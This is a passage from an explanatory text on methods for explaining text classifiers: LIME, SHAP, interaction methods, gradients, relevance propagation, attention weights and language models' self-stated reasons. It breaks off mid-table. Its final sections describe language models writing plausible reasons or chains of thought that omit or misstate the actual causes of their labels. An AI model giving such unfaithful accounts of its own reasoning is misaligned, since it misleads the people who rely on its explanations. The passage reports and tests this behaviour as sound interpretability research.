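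On longer inputs, SPEX was up to 20% better than single-word methods at predicting the model's output when random words were missing. Its main drawback is that it has to run the model many times. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many runs because it uses the fact that when a group of words has a large interaction, the smaller groups within it usually do too. In tests on sentiment and image captions, more than 80% of the groups one member smaller than a strongly interacting group were also among the strongest.

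Decision trees are good at learning patterns of this kind, so ProxySPEX fits a series of small trees to the classifier's outputs. Each tree corrects the errors of those before it, and ProxySPEX then extracts the interactions from the trees. Even so, the tests ran the classifier about 4,000 to 16,000 times for a 256-word film review.

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with a method that fits one weight per word. With more runs, the single-word method stopped improving while ProxySPEX continued to improve, which suggests that the single-word method's remaining error came from interactions. They also note that in the SPEX experiments, SHAP's values had done worse than guessing the average output every time. SHAP can therefore be good at identifying influential words but useless for predicting the score when many words are missing.

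*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) presents a further refinement called ProxySHAP. It also fits trees, but it extracts the interactions much faster and can correct for the difference between the trees and the classifier. Across 54 datasets of text, images, tables and other data, its errors were lower than those of ProxySPEX and the best older method, often by a factor of ten or more.

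The correction is of limited use for reviews. Its random error grows quickly with the number of inputs and the size of the groups, and Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. For longer texts, users would normally leave it out. The reported interactions are then those of the trees, and they describe the classifier only as well as the trees approximate it.

Reporting interactions does not completely remove the need for a rule. When VADER scores "not very good", the interaction between "not" and "good" is −3.306 without "very" and −3.816 with it. One could report either figure or their average, −3.561. Butler and colleagues give formulas for ten measures of contributions and interactions that one can calculate from the same fitted model. The only way to avoid choosing is to decide what an absent word means and then list every term for single words, pairs and larger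 groups, but that list can be very long.

Length is a problem even for the shortened lists. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 terms to describe a classifier's behaviour on one input without losing accuracy. They concede that interactions are harder to read than single-word contributions. Kang and colleagues call for better ways to display interactions.

The best evidence that SPEX finds meaningful groups comes from questions whose answers depend on several sentences of a text. Kang and colleagues found that SPEX's strongest interactions matched the sentences people had marked as necessary more closely than other interaction methods' did. However, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the human markings didn't record how the marked sentences combine. The match therefore supports SPEX's choice of sentences, but doesn't show that people understand an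 interaction when they see one.

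## Explaining a classifier by masking words: LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP remove words from a text, run the classifier on what remains and calculate each word's contribution from the changes in the output. They work on any classifier that returns a number, even if its owner keeps the parameters secret. The result is a list of words and their contributions, which looks like the breakdown of a lexicon score. But when the effect of one word depends on others, the contributions depend on which words the program removes together, what it replaces them with and how it averages the results.

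### LIME: imitating the classifier near one text

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. Their idea was that a simple model may imitate a classifier well on variants of one text, even if it cannot do so on all texts. LIME takes these steps:

1. The program lists the distinct words of the text.
2. It picks at random how many of them to delete, and which, and removes every occurrence of those words. By default it makes 5,000 variants in this way.
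3. It runs the classifier on each variant and records the probability of the category in question.
4. It gives each variant a weight, which is higher the fewer words are missing.
5. It fits a linear surrogate model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which words are present. The surrogate's coefficients are the explanation, and the user usually sees only the largest.

Take the review "Not great, leaks." The probabilities in this table are invented, but the weights are the ones LIME would use.

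| Words left | Probability of a positive review | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| not, great, leaks | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| great, leaks | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| not, leaks | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| not, great | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| not | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| great | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| leaks | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| none | 0.50 | 0.0003 |

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, show that the weight depends only on the share *q* of the distinct words that are missing:

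weight = exp(−(1 − √(1 − *q*))² / (2ν²))

The number ν, 0.25 by default, sets how close a variant must be to count as local. In 5,000 draws, each of the six partial versions comes up about 556 times. The best-fitting surrogate then has a constant of 0.765 and coefficients of −0.416 for "not", −0.324 for "leaks" and −0.057 for "great".

The surrogate does not match the classifier exactly. For the full review it predicts 0.765 − 0.416 − 0.324 − 0.057, or −0.03, although a probability cannot be negative. The surrogate reproduces about 70% of the weighted variation in the classifier's outputs. LIME's software returns this figure, called R², with the coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if a classifier is highly non-linear even close to the text, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

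The choice of ν also matters. If ν is so large that all variants count equally, the coefficients change:

| Word | Default width | All variants equal |
|---|---|---|
| not | −0.42 | −0.27 |
| great | −0.06 | +0.16 |
| leaks | −0.32 | −0.29 |

"Great" changes sign, and "leaks" overtakes "not" as the most damaging word. "Not" is present in two thirds of the two-word versions but only a third of the one-word versions, so "great" looks better when the one-word versions count for more. Mardaoui and Garreau found such a reversal with a real review, where "came" had a negative coefficient when ν was about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose ν and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

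LIME can still uncover serious errors. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a non-linear classifier to sort newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism, and it classified 94% of new messages correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Without any retraining, LIME exposed the sort of error that Reagan and colleagues thought could remain hidden from users of nonlinear methods.

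### SHAP: averaging over random orders

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which estimates each word's Shapley value, its average effect on the output over all the orders in which the words can be added. The simplest procedure starts with every word missing, puts the words back one at a time in a random order and records how much each one changes the output. It repeats this with other random orders and averages each word's changes.

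In the example, adding the words in the order "great", "not", "leaks" moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.95, then 0.20, then 0.05. Adding them in the order "leaks", "not", "great" moves it from 0.50 to 0.15, then 0.10, then 0.05.

| Word | First order | Second order | Average of the two | Average of all six orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | +0.45 | −0.05 | +0.20 | +0.14 |
| not | −0.75 | −0.05 | −0.40 | −0.28 |
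| leaks | −0.15 | −0.35 | −0.25 | −0.31 |

Every column adds up to −0.45, the difference between 0.05 and 0.50, so a correct total doesn't show that the program has sampled enough orders. Stopping after these two orders would rank "not" above "leaks", but the exact values rank "leaks" higher.

Lundberg and Lee also showed that a regression like LIME's can produce Shapley values if it uses different weights. In this version, Kernel SHAP, a variant that keeps *k* of the text's *M* words has the weight

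(*M* − 1) / [C(*M*, *k*) × *k* × (*M* − *k*)]

where C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* words from *M*. The surrogate must also match the classifier exactly on the full text and on the empty one. With three words, all six partial versions have equal weight, and the regression returns the values in the last column. With more words, the weights are largest for variants that keep one word or lack one word. Kernel SHAP is thus not local in LIME's sense, since a single surviving word counts as much as a review with a single word missing.

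Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for choosing its weights by rule of thumb, which is why its contributions may not add up to the output. They also tested SHAP against people's intuitions. In one test, a sickness score was 5 if a patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 if neither. SHAP divides the score of 2 equally between the symptoms, and people's divisions agreed with SHAP much more than with LIME. This is evidence only that SHAP's explanations seem plausible to people. The two symptoms are also interchangeable, unlike the words "not" and "great".

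### LIME on models with a known answer

One way to check an explanation method is to apply it to a model whose word contributions are already known. Mardaoui and Garreau did this mathematically for LIME, using linear models whose inputs are TF-IDF values instead of plain word counts. TF-IDF stands for term frequency and inverse document frequency, and it gives more weight to words that are frequent in the text but rare elsewhere. If a word occurs *m* times in the text, and *n* of the *N* texts in a collection contain it, its value before scaling is

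*m* × [ln((*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1)) + 1]

The program then divides all the values by the same number so that their squares add up to 1. Before this scaling, in a collection of 999 reviews, one occurrence of "the" has a value of 1 if every review contains the word, and one occurrence of "leaks" has a value of 5.6 if nine reviews contain it.

A word's exact contribution to such a model's output is its weight times its TF-IDF value. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's coefficient is approximately

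1.36 × weight × TF-IDF value

LIME therefore ranks the words correctly and gets their proportions right, but makes every contribution about 36% too large. This happens because the squares of the TF-IDF values must still add up to 1 after LIME deletes words, so the values of the remaining words rise. On average, a remaining word's value is about 1.22 times its value in the full text.

The proof assumes that ν is very large and that no word dominates the text, and it leaves out the step where LIME selects a few words to show. Even so, 100 runs of LIME matched the formula well in a test with 29 distinct words and the default ν. The result also covers only linear outputs. A logistic regression's log-odds are linear, but LIME normally explains its probability, which is not linear.

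For non-linear models, the result shows only that LIME passes a test that any sound method should pass. Mardaoui and Garreau analyse simple decision trees but leave neural networks to future work. One of their trees outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything", and 0 otherwise. For a long review with all three words and a large ν, their formulas give "food" a coefficient of about 0.7, the other two about 0.2 each, and all remaining words coefficients near zero.

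LIME thus finds the right words, but the list does not show that "about" has no effect without "everything", or that deleting "food" from this review would not change the output, because the other two words would keep it at 1. With a large ν, a LIME coefficient mainly compares the classifier's average output when a word is present with its average when other words are present. This comparison can be made for any classifier, but it can differ greatly from the word's effect in the actual review.

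### What stands in for a missing word

Few classifiers have a setting for "this word is absent", so the program has to delete the word or replace it. LIME deletes it by default. According to LIME's documentation, users can instead have the program treat each position separately, and it then replaces a missing word with the made-up word "UNKWORDZ". The documentation recommends this only for classifiers that use word order, which includes transformers. According to SHAP's documentation, SHAP by default replaces the word with the model's mask token, or with an ellipsis if the model has none.

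These stand-ins can affect the output themselves. Deleting "not" from "The lid is not good" leaves "The lid is good", which is ordinary praise, but replacing it with an ellipsis gives "The lid is … good", which sounds hesitant. Suppose that in the invented example, replacing "leaks" with a mask token gives a probability of 0.10 instead of the 0.20 for deletion, and all other outputs stay the same. The Shapley value of "not" then moves from −0.28 to −0.30 and that of "leaks" from −0.31 to −0.275, so changing this one output reverses their order.

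*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) defends the mask token as the standard choice for text and describes it as a clean baseline that creates no unfamiliar inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a better reason to use it, though the reason applies only to some models. Its model learned to predict masked tokens at every position, so the mask token came to mean "no information at this position". BERT also learned to predict masked tokens, but a BERT classifier usually sees no mask tokens while learning to label reviews.

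The classifier's score for an empty text, one with no words left, also matters, because SHAP divides the difference between that score and the full text's score among the words. If the empty text scored 0.80 instead of 0.50 in the example, every Shapley value would fall by 0.10, and "great" would drop from +0.14 to +0.04. LIME's default coefficients would hardly change, because LIME gives the empty text almost no weight. The score for an empty text is not always neutral. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) describes a classifier that averages over all its tokens and does not give an even output for a completely masked input.

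Lundberg and Lee's definition averages the output over all the inputs that share the words still present, instead of using a fixed stand-in for the missing words. For a linear model with unrelated inputs, a word's contribution is then its weight times its count minus its average count. If "great" has a weight of 2.0 and occurs 0.3 times in an average review, one "great" contributes 2.0 × (1 − 0.3) = 1.4 instead of 2.0. SHAP's text tool, however, runs the classifier on a single masked version for each set of words instead of averaging over inputs.

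### Words, tokens or phrases

The choice of unit also changes the list. By default, LIME gives all occurrences of a word one coefficient, so both uses of "great" in "Great kettle, but not a great lid" share a coefficient, even though one is praise and the other is part of a complaint. Treating positions separately gives each "great" its own coefficient. SHAP works with the model's tokens, so a rare word split into several tokens may receive several numbers.

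Combining words into a phrase can change even the values of words outside the phrase. Suppose the program treats "not great" in the example as one unit, always removing or keeping both words together. SHAP then gives "not great" −0.20 and "leaks" −0.25. When "not" and "great" were treated separately, their values added up to −0.14, and "leaks" had −0.31. The classifier and the review are the same in both cases, and both sets of values add up to −0.45.

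### How many samples are enough

For longer texts, the program can try only a tiny fraction of the possible variants, so a different random selection may produce a different explanation. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) measured this effect for a BERT classifier in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*. They explained 500 restaurant reviews five times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the variants the program draws. The table shows how well the rankings from different runs agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement.

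| Method | Rank correlation between runs | Shared tokens in the top five | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 25 variants | 0.04 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Kernel SHAP, 200 variants | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 variants | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 |
| Kernel SHAP, 8,000 variants | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 |
| 25 random orders | 0.84 | 3.4 | 184 |

With 200 variants, a common setting, two runs shared on average about one of their top five tokens. The rankings became less stable as texts got longer, and this was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suspect that a few words or phrases have a large effect on the label, and a small sample may miss the combinations that matter. They also found that the average squared difference between two lists can be tiny even when the rankings disagree, so a small difference doesn't prove that the rankings are stable.

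Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to this kind of noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified its sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's coefficients converge as the number of variants grows, but their guarantee is of little practical use because a text with 30 distinct words would need more than 10⁸⁰ variants at the default ν, ignoring constant factors. Their experiments show that 5,000 can be enough for simple models, but this is little evidence that it is enough for BERT.

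Fixing the random seed makes the explanation repeatable but no more accurate. Yang and colleagues instead trained a second BERT model to predict the Shapley values directly from the text. It learned from as few as 5,000 texts with carefully estimated values and takes under 50 milliseconds per review. It always gives the same answer for the same text, without sampling noise, but its predictions can still be wrong, and the model is also a black box.

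### Variants that nobody would write

LIME picks the number of distinct words to delete uniformly at random, from one to all of them, so the average variant lacks about half. With the default ν, a variant missing half its distinct words has a weight of 0.50. An explanation can therefore rest mostly on fragments unlike any text in the classifier's training data. If the classifier had learned to associate broken English with complaints, deleting almost any word would lower the score, and neutral words would seem positive.

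*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) gives direct evidence of such distortion for images. Blacking out parts of a picture pushed classifiers towards unrelated categories and made LIME's explanations indistinguishable from random ones. Removing the parts altogether, which a transformer allows, greatly reduced the problem. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) corrects the distortion by fitting a small linear layer to the unchanged classifier's outputs. In medical tests that included text, this worked about as well as, or better than, remedies that need more computation, such as retraining.

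Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, argue that an attribution is valid only if it is based on real data. They concede that LIME and sampled Shapley values describe how the model behaves over all possible inputs, but think this information has few practical uses. Without altering any input, their method compares how typical each feature's value is of inputs that the classifier puts in the same category and of inputs it puts in other categories.

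That avoids strange inputs but measures association instead of effect. If "stainless" and "steel" always occur together, the method gives them the same score even if the classifier does not use "steel". Deleting "steel" would show that it has no effect, but would also create a text with "stainless" alone, the kind of variant Li and Ting reject.

Other researchers keep LIME's approach but generate more natural variants. *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2023) uses a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers and back, so that small changes to the numbers produce new sentences. This also helps with short texts, for which deleting words gives too few distinct variants. The three-word review has only eight versions, however many times LIME samples them. But Cai and colleagues point out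 that the generator is itself a black box, like the classifier it helps explain.

*Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing* (Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2024) proposes an alternative called XPROB. It starts from real reviews with the opposite label and inserts words from the review being explained where the neighbouring words make them likely. Readers can inspect its steps, but the sentences it produces are not always natural. For example, one variant of "the desserts were very bland" is "the were very excellent desserts".

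In the 2024 tests on restaurant reviews with BERT, editing a text according to XPROB's explanation lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.76, compared with 0.37 for LIME. The test favours XPROB because it also inserts words that the explanation lists as evidence for the opposite label. XPROB can suggest words such as "delicious" from other reviews, while LIME lists only words already in the text. The gap therefore doesn't show how much better XPROB explains the original words. XPROB took about 1 second per explanation, and LIME took 0.15 seconds.

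*LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a large language model to fill the gaps with fluent text. Its explanations scored 34% to 135% higher than standard LIME's on ROC-AUC, a measure of ranking quality. But the replacement words can again affect the classifier's output themselves. If the language model replaces "not" with "very", the change in the output reflects both the loss of "not" and the addition of "very".

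### Explaining large language models

LIME and SHAP are still widely used. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) attributes LIME's popularity, despite its known instability, to its speed and its ability to work with any model. But when the classifier is a large language model, every variant requires another run of an expensive system. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) applied SHAP to language models that classified financial records with 21 features. Each explanation needed about 440 runs, from four random orders with 22 steps each and five substitute records at each step to fill in the missing values. With a single masked version per step, four orders for a 200-token review would take 804 runs, and the 25 orders that Yang and colleagues found fairly stable would take 5,025.

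Some researchers avoid most of these runs. *PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) trains a system once and then explains new sentences without creating variants. They report over 92% agreement with LIME and SHAP on four tasks, including detecting fake news and depression, but a method that agrees with LIME or SHAP also repeats their errors. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) runs LIME and Kernel SHAP on a cheaper language model and uses the results to explain an expensive one. These explanations are accurate only if the two models respond similarly to missing words.

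LIME and SHAP explain a number, so to use them on a model that writes whole passages, the user must first choose a function that turns the generated text into a score. A word that matters for one score, such as similarity to the original answer, may not matter for another, such as the answer's correctness.

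## Gradients, attention weights and stated reasons

LIME and SHAP need only a classifier's outputs. Anyone who also has its parameters can compute gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, or read the attention weights. Both usually take far fewer runs of the classifier than LIME or SHAP. If the classifier is a large language model, users can also ask it for its reasons. But gradients can miss words that matter, attention weights are only part of the calculation, and the stated reasons may be unrelated to how the model produced its output.

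### Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when an input changes slightly. For the log-odds of a linear classifier, the gradient for a word's count is the word's weight, and multiplying the weight by the count gives the word's contribution. The same product, called gradient times input, is a natural first attempt at explaining a neural network. A transformer's inputs are the numbers in each token's embedding, so the method multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products for each token. One backward pass through the network computes all the gradients.

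The method fails where the output levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. If the input is 2, the gradient is zero and so is the attribution, although the input is the only reason the output is 1. A confident classifier's probability levels off in much the same way. At log-odds of 6, the probability is 0.998 and its gradient is only about 0.0025 times a word's weight, so every word seems to contribute almost nothing.

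Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to solve this problem. The program starts from a baseline, which for text is often a set of embeddings filled with zeros, and moves in a straight line to the actual input. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies each average by the distance that the input has moved:

IG(*i*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

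Here *F* is the output, *x* is the input, *x*′ is the baseline and α is the share of the distance covered so far. The attributions always add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), the change in the output from the baseline. Each small step changes the output by the sum of every gradient times the distance its input moves, and these changes add up to the total.

Take the earlier classifier that scores "good" at 2, "not good" at −1, and both "not" and an empty text at 0. Let *n* and *g* stand for "not" and "good", with 0 for absent and 1 for present. The formula *F* = 2*g* − 3*ng* gives all four scores. Its gradient is −3*g* for "not" and 2 − 3*n* for "good". On the straight line from the empty text to "not good", both *n* and *g* equal α, so the attributions are:

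- "not": ∫₀¹ −3α dα = −1.5
- "good": ∫₀¹ (2 − 3α) dα = +0.5

They add up to −1, as they should. Gradient times input uses only the gradients at the end of the line and gives −3 and −1, which add up to −4.

In this example, integrated gradients match the Shapley values, but they don't always. The formula *F* = 2*g* − 3*n*²*g* also gives the same four scores, yet its integrated gradients are different:

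| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, *F* = 2*g* − 3*ng* | −1.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, *F* = 2*g* − 3*n*²*g* | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Shapley values, either formula | −1.5 | +0.5 | −1 |

The two formulas differ only when a word is partly present, which never happens in a text. In a transformer, a half-present word is an embedding at half its normal size, which usually matches no token. Integrated gradients therefore depend partly on how the network responds to inputs that no text could produce.

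For a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the formula reduces to the weight times the difference between the input and the baseline. In the linear classifier from the beginning, "great" had a weight of 2.0, "not" −0.8 and "broke" −1.9. With an empty review as the baseline, the kettle review's integrated gradients are these weights. They add up to −0.7, which takes the log-odds from the constant of 0.1 to −0.6.

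In practice, the program typically averages the gradients at 20 to 300 points, according to Sundararajan and colleagues. The total shows whether it used enough points. With a single point halfway along the line, the second formula would give −1.5 and +1.25, which add up to −0.25 instead of −1.

Other routes from the baseline to the text also give attributions with the correct total. Adding "good" first and then "not" gives "good" +2 and "not" −3. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single route that always gives equal credit to two interchangeable inputs with equal values. Shapley values, which average over many routes, also do this. The two methods can still disagree. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the first rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while Shapley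 values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other seems somewhat subjective. Attributions also depend on the baseline. If the baseline already contained "not", "good" would get −1 and "not" would get 0.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards from the output, but it divides the score according to rules at every step. Each unit passes its share of the score, called its relevance, back to the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each supplied. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 4 received 3 from one source and −1 from another, a total of 2. It passes 6 back to the first source and −2 to the second. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls the principle behind this conservation, meaning that the relevances in every layer add up to the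 output.

Attention and normalisation make conservation difficult in a transformer, as Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) show in *XAI for Transformers*. Attention multiplies the tokens' lists of numbers by weights that themselves depend on the tokens, and normalisation rescales lists of numbers to a standard spread. Ali, Schnake and colleagues prove that when gradient times input passes through normalisation, the total relevance is multiplied by ε/(ε + variance), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, more than 99.99% of the relevance disappears.

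To fix this, they treat the attention weights and the rescaling factors as fixed numbers when calculating the explanation. This is easy to program, but it gives a word no credit for changing how much attention other words receive. Suppose that "good" has a value of 3, and that "not" has a value of zero but lowers the attention on "good" from 0.8 to 0.2, so the output falls from 2.4 to 0.6. The rule assigns the whole 0.6 to "good" and nothing to "not", although deleting "not" would quadruple the output.

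A later rule, AttnLRP, splits the relevance between the attention weights and the token lists, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) explains. In tests on image classifiers, *HiLRP* (2026) found that AttnLRP preserved only 0.29 of the relevance, while fixing the attention weights preserved 0.82. Neither rule divided up the whole score, but AttnLRP was better at locating the relevant part of an image.

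Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can give different explanations for two networks that produce the same output for every input. This is a defect if the goal is to learn which words affect the label, but it matters less if the goal is to learn how a particular network calculated the label, since the two networks may calculate it differently.

### Attention weights

A transformer already computes attention weights to combine the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, so reading them off takes no extra computation. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they look like the words' shares in a lexicon average, and many researchers have displayed them as highlighted text.

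An attention weight is only a word's share, whereas a lexicon average multiplies that share by a known score. A weight of 0.4 on "great" therefore doesn't show whether the word raised or lowered the score, or by how much. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) compares several explanations of one sentiment prediction. All of them marked "questionable" as important, but only LIME and gradient times input showed that it lowered the score. Only the attention weights ranked "popular" highest.

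A transformer also has many sets of attention weights, because each layer contains several attention heads. To get one number per word, someone has to decide which layers and heads to use and whether to average their weights or take the maximum.

### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show which words are responsible for an output. They mainly used recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention weights explained the output, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should give a different output.

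Attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. For film reviews from IMDB, the average rank correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with the effect of deletion. For newsgroup messages about baseball and hockey, both correlations were below 0.15.

Jain and Wallace then replaced the attention weights and left the rest of the network unchanged. In one negative review, the network had put most of its attention on "waste", in "what a waste of time". They found other weights that put most of the attention on "was", and the network still gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. Across the datasets, they could often find very different weights that changed the output by no more than 0.01. The main exception was hospital records that the network had labelled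 as showing diabetes, probably because a few words are enough to determine the label.

Moving the attention from one word to another loses little information, probably because the recurrent network mixes the words before the attention layer averages them. The list of numbers for "was" can already contain information from "waste". In a simpler model that does not mix the words first, the correlation between attention and gradients on the film reviews rose to about 0.65.

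In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, one text at a time, rather than taking them from a trained model. An average film review has 179 words, so it is not surprising that many sets of weights lead to the same score. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation without being the only possible one.

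In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the networks needed attention at all, by training versions that gave every word equal weight. On news articles, F1 hardly changed (0.960 instead of 0.964), so they dropped the two news datasets as unsuitable for the debate over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. On the IMDB reviews, F1 fell from 0.902 to 0.879.

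Next they trained complete networks to imitate the original outputs while using attention weights as different as possible from the original ones. They also gave the weights from both kinds of network to a simple model that scores each word separately and cannot combine neighbouring words. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Texts | Original network | Network with different attention | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, original attention | Simple model, different attention |
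|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Hospital records, anaemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |

The original attention was always a better guide than equal weights, so it carries information about which words matter for the task. The adversarial attention was a much worse guide on three of the four datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the attention layer learns something meaningful in training that an adversary cannot easily fake.

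The table also supports Jain and Wallace. The network with different attention uses those weights to calculate its outputs, and on IMDB it is as accurate as the original. So the attention weights a network uses can be a poor guide to the informative words even when its labels are good. Based on their results, Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves caution against expecting attention to provide the one faithful account of a model.

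### How later work narrowed the dispute

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers and found that higher weights tended to have larger effects on the classifiers' predictions, but not reliably. Rankings based on gradients often predicted these effects better. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes similar findings for whole attention heads. When researchers removed heads one at a time, those with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important.

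According to the same paper, distinguishing plausible explanations from faithful ones resolves much of the disagreement. Attention on "waste" is a plausible explanation of a negative label, but whether it is faithful depends on what happens when someone intervenes in the model.

Lopardo and colleagues derived formulas for the gradients and LIME coefficients of a simplified transformer with one attention layer, and compared them with its attention weights. They conclude that gradients and LIME, despite their limitations, capture more useful information than attention weights. Attention weights determine how much of each token's list of numbers enters the average, but not what the later steps do with it.

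Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add some of the missing information. They measure a token's contribution to the output of an attention layer as

*c* = α × (‖*v*‖/‖*o*‖) × cos θ

Here α is the attention weight, ‖*v*‖ is the size of the token's list of numbers, ‖*o*‖ is the size of the layer's output, and θ is the angle between *v* and *o*. The contributions add up to 1, and a token's contribution is negative when θ is more than 90°. Suppose one token has 90% of the attention and a list of size 0.1, while another has 10% of the attention and a list of size 3, and both lists point in the same direction. The output has a size of 0.09 + 0.30 = 0.39, so the first token contributes 23% and the second 77%.

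This imbalance is common in large language models, which often give the first token of a text much attention although it contributes very little. Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared four measures of importance on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They removed the tokens that each measure ranked highest or lowest and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. Their own measure identified the important tokens best, and raw attention weights did worst. They excluded tokens that attract attention without carrying meaning, because removing those worsens predictions for other reasons.

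Their formula explains the output of one layer, but a classifier's label depends on everything that follows. Researchers still disagree about how much attention reveals, according to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), which notes that most of the early evidence came from classifiers rather than models that write text. But there is now little support for treating raw attention weights as word contributions. Like a lexicon's word counts, they are part of the calculation but not enough on their own to work out the score.

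### Reasons that a language model writes

A user can ask a language model to label the kettle review and then to explain the label. The model might list the decisive words or write a short rationale. It might also write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought.

The model produces these reasons the same way it produces any other text, by predicting one token after another. It learned from text written by people, so it can write what a person would say about a review. Ordinary training doesn't require these reasons to match the calculation behind the label. A model that relied on the word "kettle" could still write that it chose the label because of the broken lid. It could also write a convincing reason for a label that someone else had typed in.

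Reasoning written before the answer is more closely connected to it, because that reasoning is part of the model's input when it computes the answer. But the review is also part of the input, and a word there can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* also says that a chain of thought may give a plausible reason without being tied to the computation behind the answer.

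Unlike gradients, stated reasons can describe interactions between words, such as "not" reversing "great". This makes them attractive and also more important to check.

### Testing stated reasons

One way to test a stated reason is to delete the words it cites and classify the text again. Suppose the stated reason for a kettle review's negative label is the word "broke". If deleting "broke" changes the label, the word mattered. If the label stays the same, the reason may be wrong, but the remaining words "not great" may also be enough for a negative label. An unchanged label therefore shows that "broke" was not necessary, but doesn't show that it had no effect.

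Another test changes something in the input that should be irrelevant and checks whether the model's stated reasons mention it. A researcher might add the line "Most buyers returned this product" to some reviews. If the line turns positive labels negative and the model's reasons mention only the lid, those reasons omit a cause. This test can catch omissions, but even if the reasons mention the line, the rest of the account may be false. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies whose titles summarize what researchers have concluded: *Language models don't always say what they think* (2023) and *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025).

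Kalyvas and colleagues used a third test, in which the model has to show what would have changed its label. The model first labels a text, then edits it as little as possible to get the opposite label, and finally labels the edited version. If the label flips, the edit passes. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) stresses that the last step needs a fresh conversation, because seeing the earlier label could influence the new one.

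Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on classifying film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, the model first had to list the words that had caused its label and then change only those. They also measured how many of the edits fell on passages that people had marked as evidence. The table gives the results for some of the models on film reviews.

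| Model | Labels flipped | Labels flipped, with word list | Edits on marked evidence | Edits on marked evidence, with word list |
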